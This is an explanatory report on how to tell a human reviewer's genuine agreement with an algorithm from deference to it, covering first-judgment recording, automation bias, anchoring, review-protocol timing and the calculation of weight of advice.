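# Recording a reviewer's own judgment first: how to tell agreement with an algorithm from deference to it

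## Why agreement with an algorithm is ambiguous

Many organisations use an algorithm to propose an answer and a person to make the decision. A radiologist reads a mammogram beside a suggested category, or a loan officer weighs an application beside a predicted risk of default. The person can accept or override the proposal, and the decision is recorded under their name. In this report, that person is the reviewer (psychologists say "judge"), and the output is whatever the algorithm gives the reviewer, whether a category, a score, an estimate or a mark on an image.

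*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every regime relies on, from the human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation to the oversight duties in Article 14 of its AI Act. This safeguard works only if the reviewer would notice a wrong output. The easiest way to check is to count how often the final decision matches the output, a measure researchers call the agreement fraction. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people working with AI advice and found the agreement fraction in eight of them. They point out that it does not capture whether the agreement was appropriate.

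A reviewer may record the same label as an algorithm for quite different reasons, and the label alone doesn't show which one applied. Suppose an algorithm labels a mammogram suspicious and the radiologist does too. She may have seen the lesion herself and would have called it suspicious without the software, which is independent judgment. She may have been unsure, known that the software does better than she does on images of this sort, and given that knowledge about as much weight as it deserved, which is justified reliance. Or she may have written "suspicious" because the software did, whatever she saw in the image, which is deference.

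### Two reviewers with the same record

Two reviewers, A and B, judge the same 100 cases with the same algorithm, and each ends up agreeing with it on 95. An auditor who has only the final decisions sees that each reviewer overrode the algorithm five times, and has no basis for telling them apart. Now suppose both reviewers had recorded their answer to each case before seeing the algorithm's output (the first judgment) as well as after seeing it (the final judgment).

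| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment matched the output | 90 | 60 |
| First judgment differed from the output | 10 | 40 |
| Changed to match the output | 5 | 35 |
| Kept the first judgment | 5 | 5 |
| Final judgment matched the output | 95 | 95 |

Reviewer A's own answer matched the algorithm's in 90% of cases, and A switched to the algorithm's answer in half of the rest. Reviewer B's own answer matched in only 60% of cases, and B switched in seven-eighths of the rest. The share of disagreements in which a reviewer switches to match the algorithm is called the switch fraction. Both reviewers ended up agreeing with the algorithm in 95% of cases, so their final decisions alone don't show this difference.

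Most of the agreements are also useless as evidence about reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) exclude cases where the AI's advice matches the person's first judgment. They argue that if the final judgment is also the same, nobody can objectively tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) follow the same rule in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, an experiment in which 46 people sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI given that its recommendation differs from the person's own, so it is undefined when the two match. By that standard, 90 of A's 95 agreements and 60 of B's are excluded, and the evidence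 about reliance comes from the ten cases where A's first judgment differed from the algorithm's and the forty where B's did.

The difference matters most when the output is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it because of incorrect AI advice. Another physician might have missed the same cancer with or without the advice. Both files show the same error, but the algorithm caused the first and only failed to prevent the second. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a major ethical difference, which seems right. A correct judgment could have been lost this way in 35 of B's cases and five of A's.

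Counting overrides does little to help an auditor tell A from B, since both have the same number. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and asks organisations to look also at the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend, and individual cases in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* addresses the problem more directly. Its remedies include forcing an independent judgment before the recommendation appears and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. These two remedies belong together, because without first judgments an auditor would have to guess which 35 of B's 95 agreements to examine.

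### Deference, reliance and bias

First judgments identify the 35 cases in which B changed an answer, but they don't show why, and B may have had a good reason. Suppose B called a lung scan clear, the algorithm marked a spot near the edge of the lung, and B looked again and saw a nodule. B looked there because of the algorithm but changed the answer because of what was on the scan. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), an essay on why explanations of AI advice seldom help people decide better, gives a similar example in which a person must say whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person has to solve the maze or else trust or ignore the answer blindly. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in moments by following the line. Someone who agrees after such a check is relying on the evidence in the case. The essay adds that most explanations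 on realistic tasks, such as a list of the features behind a prediction that someone will reoffend, allow no such check. On those tasks, a reviewer who changes an answer will often have little to go on except trust in the algorithm.

That last situation is called deference. The reviewer adopts the output because the algorithm gave it, without judging that the case evidence supports the change. B would have deferred if B had looked at the lung scan again, still seen nothing, and reported a nodule anyway.

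Deferring to a better judge can be sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure of a case and takes the AI's answer has behaved well, even if this is the one case in a hundred thousand that the AI gets wrong. The essay uses the example to argue against a common definition of appropriate reliance, on which people should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. It calls this outcome-graded reliance, because nobody can apply the definition until the result is known. The definition can also classify identical behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and get the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who followed the prediction both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately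 once. The essay prefers strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the person follows the AI in cases where it can be *expected* to do better than the person.

Justified reliance here means that the reviewer shifts their judgment towards the algorithm's output by as much as its accuracy, relative to their own, warrants. Deference concerns the reason for the shift rather than its size, so one decision can be both deference and justified reliance.

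Whether B's 35 changes were justified therefore depends on how often the algorithm was right, which the table above leaves out. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions, so that either B or the algorithm is right in each of B's 40 disputes. If the algorithm is right in 36 of them, B would get four right by never changing and 36 by always changing, so giving way nearly every time is good policy even if B could not defend a single change. If the algorithm is right in only ten, B would get 30 right by never changing and ten by always changing. B's behaviour is the same in both versions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to show more generally that taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. Finding out which version describes B requires a reference standard, meaning the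 best available determination of the correct answer, such as a biopsy result.

Even where the algorithm is clearly better, always deferring to it can be a mistake if some of its errors are systematic. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish these from random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could detect. If all the errors are random, a reviewer who wants the most correct answers should always follow whichever party is better on average. If some are systematic, a reviewer can learn to recognise them and override the output there, and may then be more accurate than either the algorithm or the person alone. A reviewer who always defers is only as accurate as the algorithm. An organisation that employs B to catch errors, and whose algorithm makes errors that B could learn to catch, has a reason to worry about those 35 changes even if they raised B's score.

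Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct reading. In the example, B would show it by giving way in disputes where B had been right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested for it by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard category scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 incorrect. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was incorrect, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. The figures were 24.8% and 81.3% for moderately experienced readers, and 19.8% and 79.7% for inexperienced ones.

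Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for gaps this large, but the gaps are a finding about groups of readers. The radiologists could see the suggestion when they gave their ratings, so any single wrong rating could be one the reader would have given without it.

Anchoring is a pull towards a value that the reviewer has already seen or given, beyond what that value is worth as evidence. If B had seen every output before looking at the case, B might have started from the algorithm's answer, looked for reasons to depart from it, found few, and sincerely reported the result as B's own opinion. A "first judgment" recorded at that point might have matched the output on 90 cases, which would have made B look just like A. Reviewers can also anchor on their own answers. A kept five first judgments that disagreed with the algorithm, and if the algorithm was much more accurate on those cases,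 A may have kept them mainly because A had already written them down. The two-reviewer table doesn't contain enough information to distinguish either kind of anchoring from reasonable revision.

### Who records first judgments

Two research traditions have long recorded a person's answer before and after help, for different reasons.

Psychologists who study advice record a person's judgment before showing them the advice so that they can measure its influence. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and then give a revised estimate. Because the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate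 how far a person moved toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. This measure is called the weight of advice.

Research on AI advice adopted the procedure, known as the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again. Such experiments are cheap and tightly controlled, but 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise. How experienced radiologists treat an algorithm's output is a separate question, and radiology has its own evidence on it.

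Radiologists adopted the same sequence for a practical reason. Software that marks suspicious spots on an image can catch lesions the reader missed, and it can do that after the reader has finished. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a 2017 paper from a British lung cancer screening trial, describes the steps. The radiologist reads the scan independently, submits it to the software, goes through it again to assess the software's marks, and settles on final findings. In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021), nine general physicians and nine radiologists worked in this order. They drew a box around every nodule they saw on a chest radiograph, and only then saw the boxes that the software drew. The unaided boxes served as the baseline for measuring how much the software helped.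 They could equally be used to find out when a reader abandoned a correct reading, although that was not the study's purpose.

### When the reviewer sees the output

Both traditions depend on timing, and there are three possible orders.

With *output first*, the reviewer starts from the algorithm's answer and checks it. Radiologists call the AI the "first reader" here, and *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, noted that no system was yet licensed for clinical use in that role. With *output throughout*, which radiologists call concurrent reading, the reviewer can see the results throughout the reading. With *output after the first judgment*, the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the algorithm's. Radiologists call this the second-reader protocol, with the software as the second reader. According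 to the guide, most commercial algorithms had been validated for concurrent or second reading.

The order in which reviewers see an algorithm's output and give their own judgment can affect how well they perform. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of detection software in radiology, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists the timing of the software's marks, concurrent or second read, among the factors that may affect clinical performance. The order also affects what can be measured. Reviewers who see the output before or while they judge a case give only one answer, which can't show whether they agreed independently or deferred. Raees and Papangelis note that concurrent experiments have no switch to observe, since there is no earlier answer to switch from. Four of their 22 studies used a concurrent design, some of them alongside a sequential one, and 20 had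 people answer before they saw the advice.

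## What makes a first judgment independent

A first judgment can expose deference only if the algorithm had no part in it. The reviewer has to record it before seeing the output and be unable to change it later. The judgment has to be based on the case evidence, not on material derived from the output, such as a file the algorithm has already marked up. The reviewer also has to make a real effort to get it right, because someone who only wants to reach the next screen might type anything.

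### Where the design comes from

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system in 1995. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), they found that existing research did not cover the common situation in which one person is responsible for the decision and others only advise. Research on group decisions mostly dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions left other people out.

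Sniezek and Buckley compared decision makers who chose an answer before receiving advice, those who saw the advice first, and those who had no information except the advice. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, report that Sniezek and Buckley found people more likely to rely on a highly confident advisor than on a less confident one.

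The version in which people answer first, which leaves two answers to compare, became the usual procedure in advice research.

### The four conditions

An independent first judgment is recorded before the reviewer sees any advice. Koehler and Beauregard tested what goes wrong when the advice comes first. In their first experiment, they put 120 students into 40 groups of three. One student in each group, the advisor, guessed the years of 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670. The second student guessed each year before seeing the advisor's guess, and the third guessed after seeing it. All three then judged how likely it was that the true year fell within a given range around the advisor's guess.

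By that last step, the two students who received advice had the same information. If seeing the guess first had only given a student information, both should have been equally confident in it. Across three experiments, the students who saw the guess first were more confident. Koehler and Beauregard conclude that the guess had already shifted what these students took to be their own opinion, which then seemed to confirm the advisor's guess. They call this an illusion of confirmation.

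The result counts against showing reviewers the output first and asking afterwards what they would have said alone. Koehler and Beauregard's third experiment did something very similar. Students who had seen the advisor's guess gave an "own" estimate, which was supposed to leave the guess out, and then a final one that could use it. Koehler and Beauregard also cite work by Wilson and colleagues (1996) in which neither warnings nor rewards for accuracy removed the influence of a number seen beforehand. A radiologist with a scan has more to go on than students guessing dates, so a professional's opinion may shift less, but the students seemed unaware that theirs had shifted at all.

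*Locked against later editing.* A reviewer who can edit the first judgment after seeing the output can erase the evidence of deference. Reviewer B in the earlier example changed 35 answers to match the algorithm. If B also altered 30 of those first answers to match, B's record would be identical to reviewer A's, with 90 first judgments that matched the output and ten that differed, of which five were changed and five kept.

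B could do this without being dishonest. Koehler and Beauregard point to research on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an answer to overestimate how well they would have known it beforehand. A reviewer who can now see the nodule may sincerely believe that "clear" was a misclick. Some first entries really are misclicks, so a sensible system keeps the original entry and stores any correction beside it, with the time of each.

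The reviewer should reach the first judgment from the case evidence, such as the scan, the application or the patient's history. Heat maps, highlighted passages and priority flags reveal part of the algorithm's output, even if the software hides the final score. Telling reviewers to ignore these cues is a weak safeguard. Koehler and Beauregard describe an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay (1993) in which participants read a list of plausible answers to general-knowledge questions. The researchers told them that every answer was wrong. Participants still gave those answers more often, and more confidently, than they would have without the list.

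In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group estimated each food, saw five other people's estimates and then revised. The other group had no case evidence. They saw only a letter code for each food and six estimates from people who knew what it was. The students who answered first reduced their average error from 91.2 to 76.2 when they revised, but kept their original figure 52.5% of the time. The group that didn't know the foods had an average error of 66.0.

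The 89 participants in a second study were not asked for a first estimate, and the group that knew the foods still did worse (76.0 against 66.1). Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel infer that people who know what they are judging form a private estimate even when nobody asks for one, and then favour advice close to it.

Independence therefore does not guarantee a more accurate final answer. The students with letter codes, who did not know what the foods were, pooled other people's estimates well, but they could not have noticed if all six people had made the same mistake. An organisation that employs a reviewer to check an algorithm needs someone who knows enough about the case to notice such a mistake.

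An independent first judgment takes real effort. A reviewer who knows that the output is one click away has a reason to make a rough guess. Rough guesses differ from the output more often than careful answers do, and the reviewer then sensibly abandons them, which looks like heavy reliance on the algorithm. Lazy answers can also make a reviewer look like an excellent independent judge. In a screening programme where 99 scans in 100 are clear, a reviewer who types "clear" every time will match a good algorithm on nearly every case.

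Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel paid their students extra for each estimate within 15% of the correct answer. Few workplaces can pay for accuracy this way, and placeholder entries are a problem in any busy service. An auditor can at least compare first judgments with the reference standard, especially in the rare cases that a placeholder would get wrong.

### Forensic science's version

Forensic laboratories arrived at a similar procedure for a different reason. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, with a clean print from a known person. An examiner who has just studied the clean print may begin to see its features in the mark. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes a method called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the mark and documents its features before seeing the clean print. The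 examiner may revise the analysis afterwards, but the method restricts such changes and requires a record of them.

In this procedure the examiner writes down features as well as a verdict, which would be useful in other fields too. Suppose a radiologist lists the shadows she has noticed on a scan, calls it clear, and changes her answer after the software marks a spot. If the spot is on her list, she had seen it and changed her mind about what it means. If it isn't, she had missed it until the software pointed it out. Her two verdicts alone wouldn't show which had happened.

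### What form the record takes

The form of the first judgment determines what anyone can measure later.

| Form of the record | Example | What it lets one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Suspicious" | Whether the reviewer switched to match the output |
| Number | An expected loss of 4,000 euros | How far the reviewer moved towards the output |
| Probability | A 30% chance of cancer | Movement on a yes-or-no question, even if the category stays the same |
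| Category with confidence | "Clear", 60 out of 100 | Whether the reviewer gave way mainly when unsure |

A category is the natural record for most reviews, but it is also the coarsest. Treffenstädt notes that when people make choices, researchers usually measure advice taking as the proportion of final decisions that matched the advice, so the measure's precision depends heavily on the number of decisions. A reviewer who disagreed with the algorithm three times can only have a switch fraction of zero, a third, two thirds or one. If the reviewer records a number instead, a single case can show a partial move toward the algorithm's answer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives this as the advantage of numerical tasks, such as guessing the year the Suez Canal opened, because the distance a person moves is a continuous measure of trust, while a choice shows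 only whether the person trusted the advice.

Probabilities bring some of that precision to yes-or-no questions. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of cancer at 30%, sees the output "suspicious" and raises the figure to 45%. If the reviewer calls anything below 50% clear, a record of categories alone would show no change. Probabilities also provide some information about cases that Schemmer and colleagues exclude because the first judgment already matched the output. A reviewer who goes from 60% to 95% after the algorithm agrees has relied on it considerably, though both figures count as "suspicious".

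Confidence ratings need careful wording. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment on advice from machine-learning models, participants made a yes-or-no decision and rated their confidence on a slider from 0, "absolutely not confident", to 100, "very confident". The slider started at 0, so a 0 could mean real doubt or an untouched slider. Nobody can check whether a person was right to feel "very confident", either. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked their students how confident they were, as a percentage, that an estimate fell within 15% of the correct answer, which can be checked. The students who answered first were less accurate than those with only letter codes but more confident, averaging 56% against 47%, so a confident first judgment, though worth recording, may not be a good one.

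Whatever its form, the first judgment should use the same scale as the algorithm's output. If a reviewer first records "probably fine" and the algorithm gives a risk score of 0.37, we can't measure whether the reviewer then moved towards the score.

### Hard cases

A worklist sorted by the algorithm's score can influence a reviewer's first judgment even when no score has appeared on the screen and the reviewer seems to meet every condition for independence. The algorithm's output determines the order of the cases, so a reviewer who knows how the list works expects to find something wrong with the first one.

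In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested how ranking affects fingerprint examiners. When an examiner searches a database for a crime-scene print, the software lists candidates with the most similar at the top. The researchers gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists during their normal casework and varied the position of the true match. The match's position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, and sometimes did so when the true match was further down.

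The examiners were choosing among candidates for one print, whereas a worklist ranks separate cases, so the effect may differ in size, but the mechanism plausibly carries over. If sorting by urgency is worth keeping for patients' sake, the organisation could shuffle a sample of non-urgent cases and treat only the first judgments on those cases as independent.

Suppose a lender's software condenses a 60-page loan application into one page and also predicts the risk of default. If it predicts first and writes the page to explain the prediction, the loan officer is reading an argument for the output, and the officer's first judgment isn't independent. If it writes the page first and predicts from that, the page isn't derived from the output, so the judgment would count as independent on a strict reading of the conditions. But the officer still sees only what the software selected. If the summary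 omits a second income, neither the officer's judgment nor the prediction will account for it. It is safer for the officer to open the original file before recording a first judgment, at least for the cases that an auditor will use.

After a thousand cases, a reviewer may have learned to predict the algorithm's output without seeing it. Hiding the output when it matches the reviewer's answer doesn't prevent this. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?* participants received advice only when it differed from their first decision, and in a system like that a reviewer soon learns that no advice means agreement. The first judgment of a reviewer who can predict the output could be an honest reading of the case, improved by what they have learned from the algorithm, or a guess at what the algorithm will say, made to avoid a dispute.

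A reviewer may agree with the algorithm more often over time because they have become better at reading scans or because they have learned to guess its answers. The timing of the entries is the same in both cases, but the algorithm's errors can help distinguish them. Better reading should increase agreement only when the algorithm is right, whereas guessing its answers will increase agreement whether it is right or wrong. A new version of the software provides another test, since a reviewer who keeps making the old version's characteristic mistakes probably learned them from it.

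A reviewer and an algorithm can make the same mistake when they rely on the same flawed records. Suppose a credit file lists a default that belongs to another person with the same name. The loan officer reads the file carefully, records "refuse" and locks the answer. The algorithm, working from the same file, also recommends refusal. Their agreement is not evidence that refusal is right, even though the officer has met all four conditions.

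### Independent procedure and independent errors

The loan officer's first judgment is procedurally independent, because the algorithm's output didn't influence it. But its errors are not independent of the algorithm's. Errors are independent when the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the algorithm gets wrong than on other cases. The four conditions ensure procedural independence, but they can't make the errors independent.

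Suppose the reviewer and the algorithm each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on about 81 cases and both wrong on about one (10% of 10%). They will agree on about 82 cases, and nearly 99% of those agreements will be correct. If the same ten flawed records mislead them both, they will agree on all 100 cases and be wrong on ten. Because they share these errors, their agreement is no more reliable than either answer alone, and the algorithm's output deserves less weight when the reviewer revises a judgment.

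Guo and colleagues measure what the organisation loses with the value of rational complementation. This is the most an ideal decision maker could gain by choosing case by case between the person's answer and the AI's, compared with always following whichever is better on average. When the two never disagree, as with the ten flawed records, that value is zero, and the organisation is paying for a second judgment that adds no accuracy.

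Research on human advisors describes the same problem. Yousif et al. (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, call a consensus illusory when several sources appear to support a claim but all depend on a single one. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, reason that advisors who use the same database should add less information than independent ones but agree more, and that people should be more confident in advice that agrees. If so, people would be more confident in advice from advisors who share a database, even though that advice gives them less information.

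Advisors' judgments can be correlated even if they don't share a database. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models five factors behind the correlation between experts' judgments and finds that a central one is the correlation between the cues they use. For example, two doctors who have never met will tend to give the same answer if one relies on a patient's weight and the other on blood pressure, because weight and blood pressure often rise together.

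A second opinion can be useful even when both reviewers have the same information. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) predicted that the average of several people's probability estimates would be highly diagnostic if the estimates were independent of one another given the truth. If the estimates differed only by random error, they predicted that the average might still be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance would happen about 70% of the time. Both predictions proved fairly robust when tested. Averaging can cancel one person's careless slip, but it can't correct a mistake in the file that everybody read. Having two radiologists read the same image has the same limit when the image is poor.

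Finding errors that the reviewer and the algorithm share takes a reference standard that doesn't depend on the records they both used. Timestamps and locked entries cannot reveal such errors. A biopsy can show that both missed a cancer, whereas another look at the same blurred image may well repeat the mistake. In lending, a shared error may never be discovered, because an applicant whom both the officer and the algorithm reject never gets the chance to repay.

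## Weight of advice and how to calculate it

An auditor who has a reviewer's first judgment, the algorithm's output and the reviewer's final judgment on one numerical scale can work out how far the reviewer moved. Written as a formula, the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (output − first judgment)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 40%, sees that an algorithm puts it at 70%, and settles on 55%. The algorithm's figure was 30 points from hers and she moved 15 points towards it, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had gone to 70. The same formula works when the algorithm's figure is lower than the doctor's. A doctor who starts at 70, sees 40 and settles on 55 has moved −15 points across a gap of −30, which is again 0.5.

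A little algebra turns the formula round:

final judgment = weight × output + (1 − weight) × first judgment

Like a changed category, the weight shows only the doctor's final figure, not how she reached it. She may not have averaged her own figure with the algorithm's, even though writing the weight this way makes it look as if she did.

### Where the measure came from

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training in estimating how many cattle had a virus, then took away the feedback and offered them advice. Participants based their estimates on the size and colour of an area on a map of Britain, where the colour showed how dangerous the virus was. According to Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, this was the first study to report a weight of advice. The weights mostly fell between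 0.2 and 0.3, so participants kept most of their own estimate.

Participants moved towards advice for reasons other than accuracy, too. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced participants in *Taking advice* also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for any serious mistake. A doctor might move towards an algorithm's estimate for the same reason.

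Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) helped establish egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own estimate more weight than someone else's. As Pálfi and colleagues describe the work, people answered general-knowledge questions with help from a randomly assigned adviser, either poor or good. They could judge the adviser only from the correct answers, which they saw as they went along. On average, they gave the poor adviser's advice a weight of 0.26 and the good adviser's a weight of 0.52.

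Pálfi and colleagues used the measure on a task much closer to a professional reviewer's work. They gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients whose symptoms could suggest bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP estimated how many people out of 100 with the same symptoms and risk factors would have the disease. The GP then saw the description again with an estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator for general practice, and gave a final figure. GPs who wanted to keep their first figure had to retype it, so that nobody would keep it out of laziness. The average weight of advice was 0.54.

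### Where the formula breaks down

To calculate an average like that, researchers have to decide what to do with answers that don't fit the formula. The doctor's 40, 70 and 55 fit it, but the other rows in this table do not.

| First judgment | Output | Final judgment | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 55 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | Undefined |
| 40 | 70 | 76 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 70 | 34 | −0.2 |
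| 68 | 70 | 71 | 1.5 |

If the first judgment equals the output, the formula divides by zero. This happened in 215 of the 3,140 answers (7%) in the GP experiment. Categorical judgments have the same problem, because a first judgment that already matches the output can't show whether the reviewer relied on the algorithm.

The doctor who goes from 40 to 76 has overshot the algorithm's 70. She may have mistyped, or the algorithm's high figure may have led her to reread the file, notice that the patient had lost weight, and decide that the risk was higher than both her first estimate and the algorithm's. The doctor who drops from 40 to 34 may have reread the file and found a harmless explanation for the patient's bleeding. Both changes could be good medicine, but neither makes sense as a mixture of the two estimates.

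The last row in the table is more of a nuisance, because nothing unusual has happened. The doctor moved three points, from 68 to 71, which gives a weight of 1.5 because the output was 70, but would give only 0.1 if the output were 98. If her other nine weights were all 0.3, this one case would raise her average to 0.42.

Small gaps cause a further problem when reviewers enter whole numbers. If a GP says 5 and then sees an output of 4, there is no whole number in between. The weight must be 0 or 1 unless the final answer falls outside the two figures, even if the GP wanted to compromise. QCancer's estimates for the patients in the GP experiment had a median of about 4%, so rounding probably accounts for some of the weights of exactly 0 or 1, although the average gap was 16.5 points.

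Some researchers avoid negative weights by ignoring the direction of movement. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) divided the absolute change by the absolute gap. Calculated this way, the doctor who moved from 40 to 34, away from the algorithm, scores +0.2, the same as if she had moved to 46.

That choice may have affected their result. They had 96 students estimate flight distances between European cities, with advice from earlier participants. Students who had gone a night without sleep moved 43% of the way to the advice on average, compared with 34% for those who had slept. But tired people may also give more erratic second estimates, and this version of the formula counts every random change as advice taking, so some of the nine-point difference could be noise.

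### What the usual remedies distort

Many researchers truncate the weights, replacing every weight below 0 with 0 and every weight above 1 with 1. Pálfi and colleagues did this to 3% of answers in the GP experiment, and Häusser and colleagues reduced 8% of theirs to 1.

Truncating weights to the range 0 to 1 can make a reviewer appear to rely on an algorithm they ignored. Suppose a reviewer ignores the algorithm but enters estimates with a slider that is hard to place exactly. On two cases, the reviewer's first judgment is 68 and the output is 70, and the second entries are 67 and 69. The weights are −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly average to 0. Truncation changes them to 0 and 0.5, so the reviewer appears to have given the algorithm an average weight of 0.25. If a reviewer adopted the output every time with the same slider error, the entries would be 69 and 71, and truncation would lower the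 average weight from 1 to 0.75.

Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 are not rare. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people used a slider to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, and 26% of the weights fell outside that range. After truncation, a chart of the weights had tall peaks at 0 and 1, as if many people had ignored the recommendation or adopted it exactly. The raw data had no such peaks, probably because people who meant to repeat a number missed it slightly with the mouse.

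**Dropping cases.** *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* (Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers clean such data. The 177 participants estimated the age and trustworthiness of 24 faces, saw the average estimate of earlier participants, and revised their own estimates. The researchers dropped trials where the first estimate equalled the advice (2.6% for age and 1.0% for trustworthiness) and weights below −1.3 or above 1.3 (0.6% and 1.4%). They moved the few remaining values that were more than three standard deviations from the average closer to it.

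Of the awkward cases in the table, this rule would keep the weights of 1.2 and −0.2 and discard the 1.5. The cut-offs are also lopsided, because 1.3 is only 0.3 above full adoption, while −1.3 is 1.3 below ignoring the advice. Noise of 0.4 around a weight of 0 gives −0.4 and 0.4, and the rule keeps both. The same noise around a weight of 1 gives 0.6 and 1.4, and the rule discards the 1.4. It therefore understates the reliance of people who rely heavily on the advice. The rule affected too few trials to matter much for Phillips and colleagues, but an organisation with many small gaps could lose far more.

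Dropping every case with a small gap between the first estimate and the advice would remove noise, but it would also remove many weights of zero and so raise the average. Schultze et al. (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people are much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice is close to it.

A weight of 0 means that the reviewer's figure didn't change, but the output may still have made the reviewer surer of it, especially if the two were close. Schultze et al. found that the closer the advice was to people's first estimates, the more confident they became in their final ones, even when they gave the advice no weight. The GPs reacted similarly. They had also given a range that they were almost certain contained the right figure, and after seeing QCancer's estimate they narrowed it in 41% of answers and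 widened it in 17%. They tended to narrow it more when the estimate was close to their own.

**Regression.** Instead of calculating a ratio for each case, a researcher can plot every case on a chart, with the gap between first judgment and output along the bottom and the reviewer's shift up the side. The slope of the best-fitting line then measures reliance. If the line passes through zero, the slope is:

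slope = sum of (gap × shift) ÷ sum of (gap × gap)

Each shift equals the weight multiplied by the gap, so the slope is an average of the individual weights in which each case counts in proportion to the square of its gap. The doctor who moved 15 points across a gap of 30 and three points across a gap of two has weights of 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.0. Her slope is (450 + 6) ÷ (900 + 4), or about 0.50. The two-point gap has almost no influence on the slope, a case with no gap adds nothing, and there is no need to truncate any weights. For these reasons, *In human–machine trust* suggests the slope as a better measure than the average of truncated weights.

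A few large disagreements can dominate the result, because a gap of 60 points counts 900 times as much as a gap of two. This may suit an auditor who cares mostly about large disagreements, but the result no longer describes the reviewer's typical case.

The measures give different results for the same answers in the GP experiment. The average weight was 0.54, while the slope was 0.67. The GPs also closed about 62% of the total distance, since on average they started 16.5 points from the algorithm's estimates and moved 10.2 points towards them. Pálfi and colleagues warn that even the slope is too simple, because GPs moved proportionally less as the gap grew. Their fitted curve has a slope of 0.78 for the smallest gaps and roughly 0.6 for gaps of 50 points.

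One reviewer's answers also resemble one another, and so do different reviewers' answers to the same case. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends a mixed-effects regression to account for this. The model gives each reviewer and each case a separate adjustment, so that one stubborn reviewer or one confusing case isn't mistaken for a general pattern. It treats the reviewer's first judgment and the algorithm's output as separate pieces of information and estimates how much each contributes to the final judgment.

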